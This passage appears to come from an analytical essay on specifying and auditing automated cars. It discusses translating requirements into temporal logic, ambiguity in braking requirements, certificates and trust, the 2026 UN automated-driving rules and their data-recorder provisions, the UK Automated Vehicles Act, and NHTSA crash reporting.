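The experiment doesn't measure how well engineers check cars, because the task was new to everyone, mistakes cost only a small payment, and experts normally have software to help them. A model checker, for example, can display a plan that loses, so the person has the easier job of judging a single example. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing example runs next to the specification. But a model checker needs a definition of losing, and for a car on a public road, someone has to write that definition correctly.

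Other researchers are working on the translation step. Luckcuck describes FRET, a tool that converts engineers' requirements from a restricted form of English into temporal logic. *ReasonSTL* (2026) and *Feedback Makes Perfect* both cover translating natural language into STL. People may need the most help with this step. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues discuss, people made many mistakes when turning English into temporal logic but tended to do well in the opposite direction. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating proven properties back into ordinary language so that people without a background in formal methods can compare them with what they wanted, but they did not test this with people.

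A translator can't remove an ambiguity that the writer hasn't noticed. "The car must stop within two seconds of detecting a pedestrian" could mean that the car has to start braking within two seconds or be stationary by then. At 15 metres per second, a car with the brakes from the earlier example needs at least 2.5 seconds to stop, so it can't meet the stricter reading.

These results concern understanding, not trust. A certificate might raise a passenger's trust in a car even if the passenger doesn't read it, just as explanations with no useful content have reassured people in some studies. To test whether certificates calibrate trust, researchers could show the same certificate for braking on dry roads to people riding in dry weather and to people riding in rain. If trust rose equally in both groups, the certificate would have led the people riding in rain to overtrust the car.

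### What the law makes a car record

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules are two texts under separate treaties, which the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027, whereas UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they were expected to take effect in about a month. The separate treaties may explain the difference.

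The rules resemble assume-guarantee reasoning. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, the maker must describe the conditions the system is designed for, including roads, weather and lighting, and then present a safety case arguing that the risk under those conditions is not unreasonable. The draft states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical limits and requires no particular technology. A maker can therefore use an end-to-end network if it can argue convincingly that the car is safe.

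Cars also need a data recorder, which *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares to an aircraft's black box. The recorder logs whether the automated system was in control, whether it asked a person to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs describes an amendment to the draft that made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Negotiators changed the recording rules again before the June vote, so the final details may differ. Older crash recorders hold much less of this information. UN Regulation 160, on EUR-Lex, excludes audio and video from their data.

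Images would help in a case like the Molly problem because, as SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out, a collision may have no human witnesses. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a 7-second recording would have covered that whole period. But images would not have shown that the software kept changing the woman's label. To learn that, investigators would need the software's own record, or good enough images and a copy of the exact software to run on them.

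Makers have the closest thing to a duty to explain. Sidley reports that the draft requires them to investigate and report safety-relevant events, and to supply information that helps authorities interpret the recorded data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a display that shows people in the car when the automated system was switched on or off. This information could establish who was driving, but it could not explain why the car stopped beside a cone.

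CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, wants limits on data recording. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), it warns that keeping non-essential data would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. This is a stronger argument against storing everything than against keeping a few seconds around a crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company, rather than the person in the driving seat, responsible for how a car drives itself. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent further harm, not to assign blame. The Act leaves much of the detail about what data companies must collect and share to regulations and the conditions of each authorisation.

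The UN rules do not automatically take effect in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country follows its own process and can notify the UN if it decides not to adopt them. Sidley found no comparable federal regulation in March 2026 and thought it almost certain that the United States would not copy the UN text into its law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

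NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated and Level 2 systems. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in March, NHTSA sought to extend that programme with changes. It later asked for three more years, with shorter reports that focus on safety-critical information. Shorter reports cost companies less, but they may leave out details that an outside researcher would need to find a crash's cause. Even a formal report to the regulator may not give the cause of a problem, as with Waymo's recall over flooded roads.
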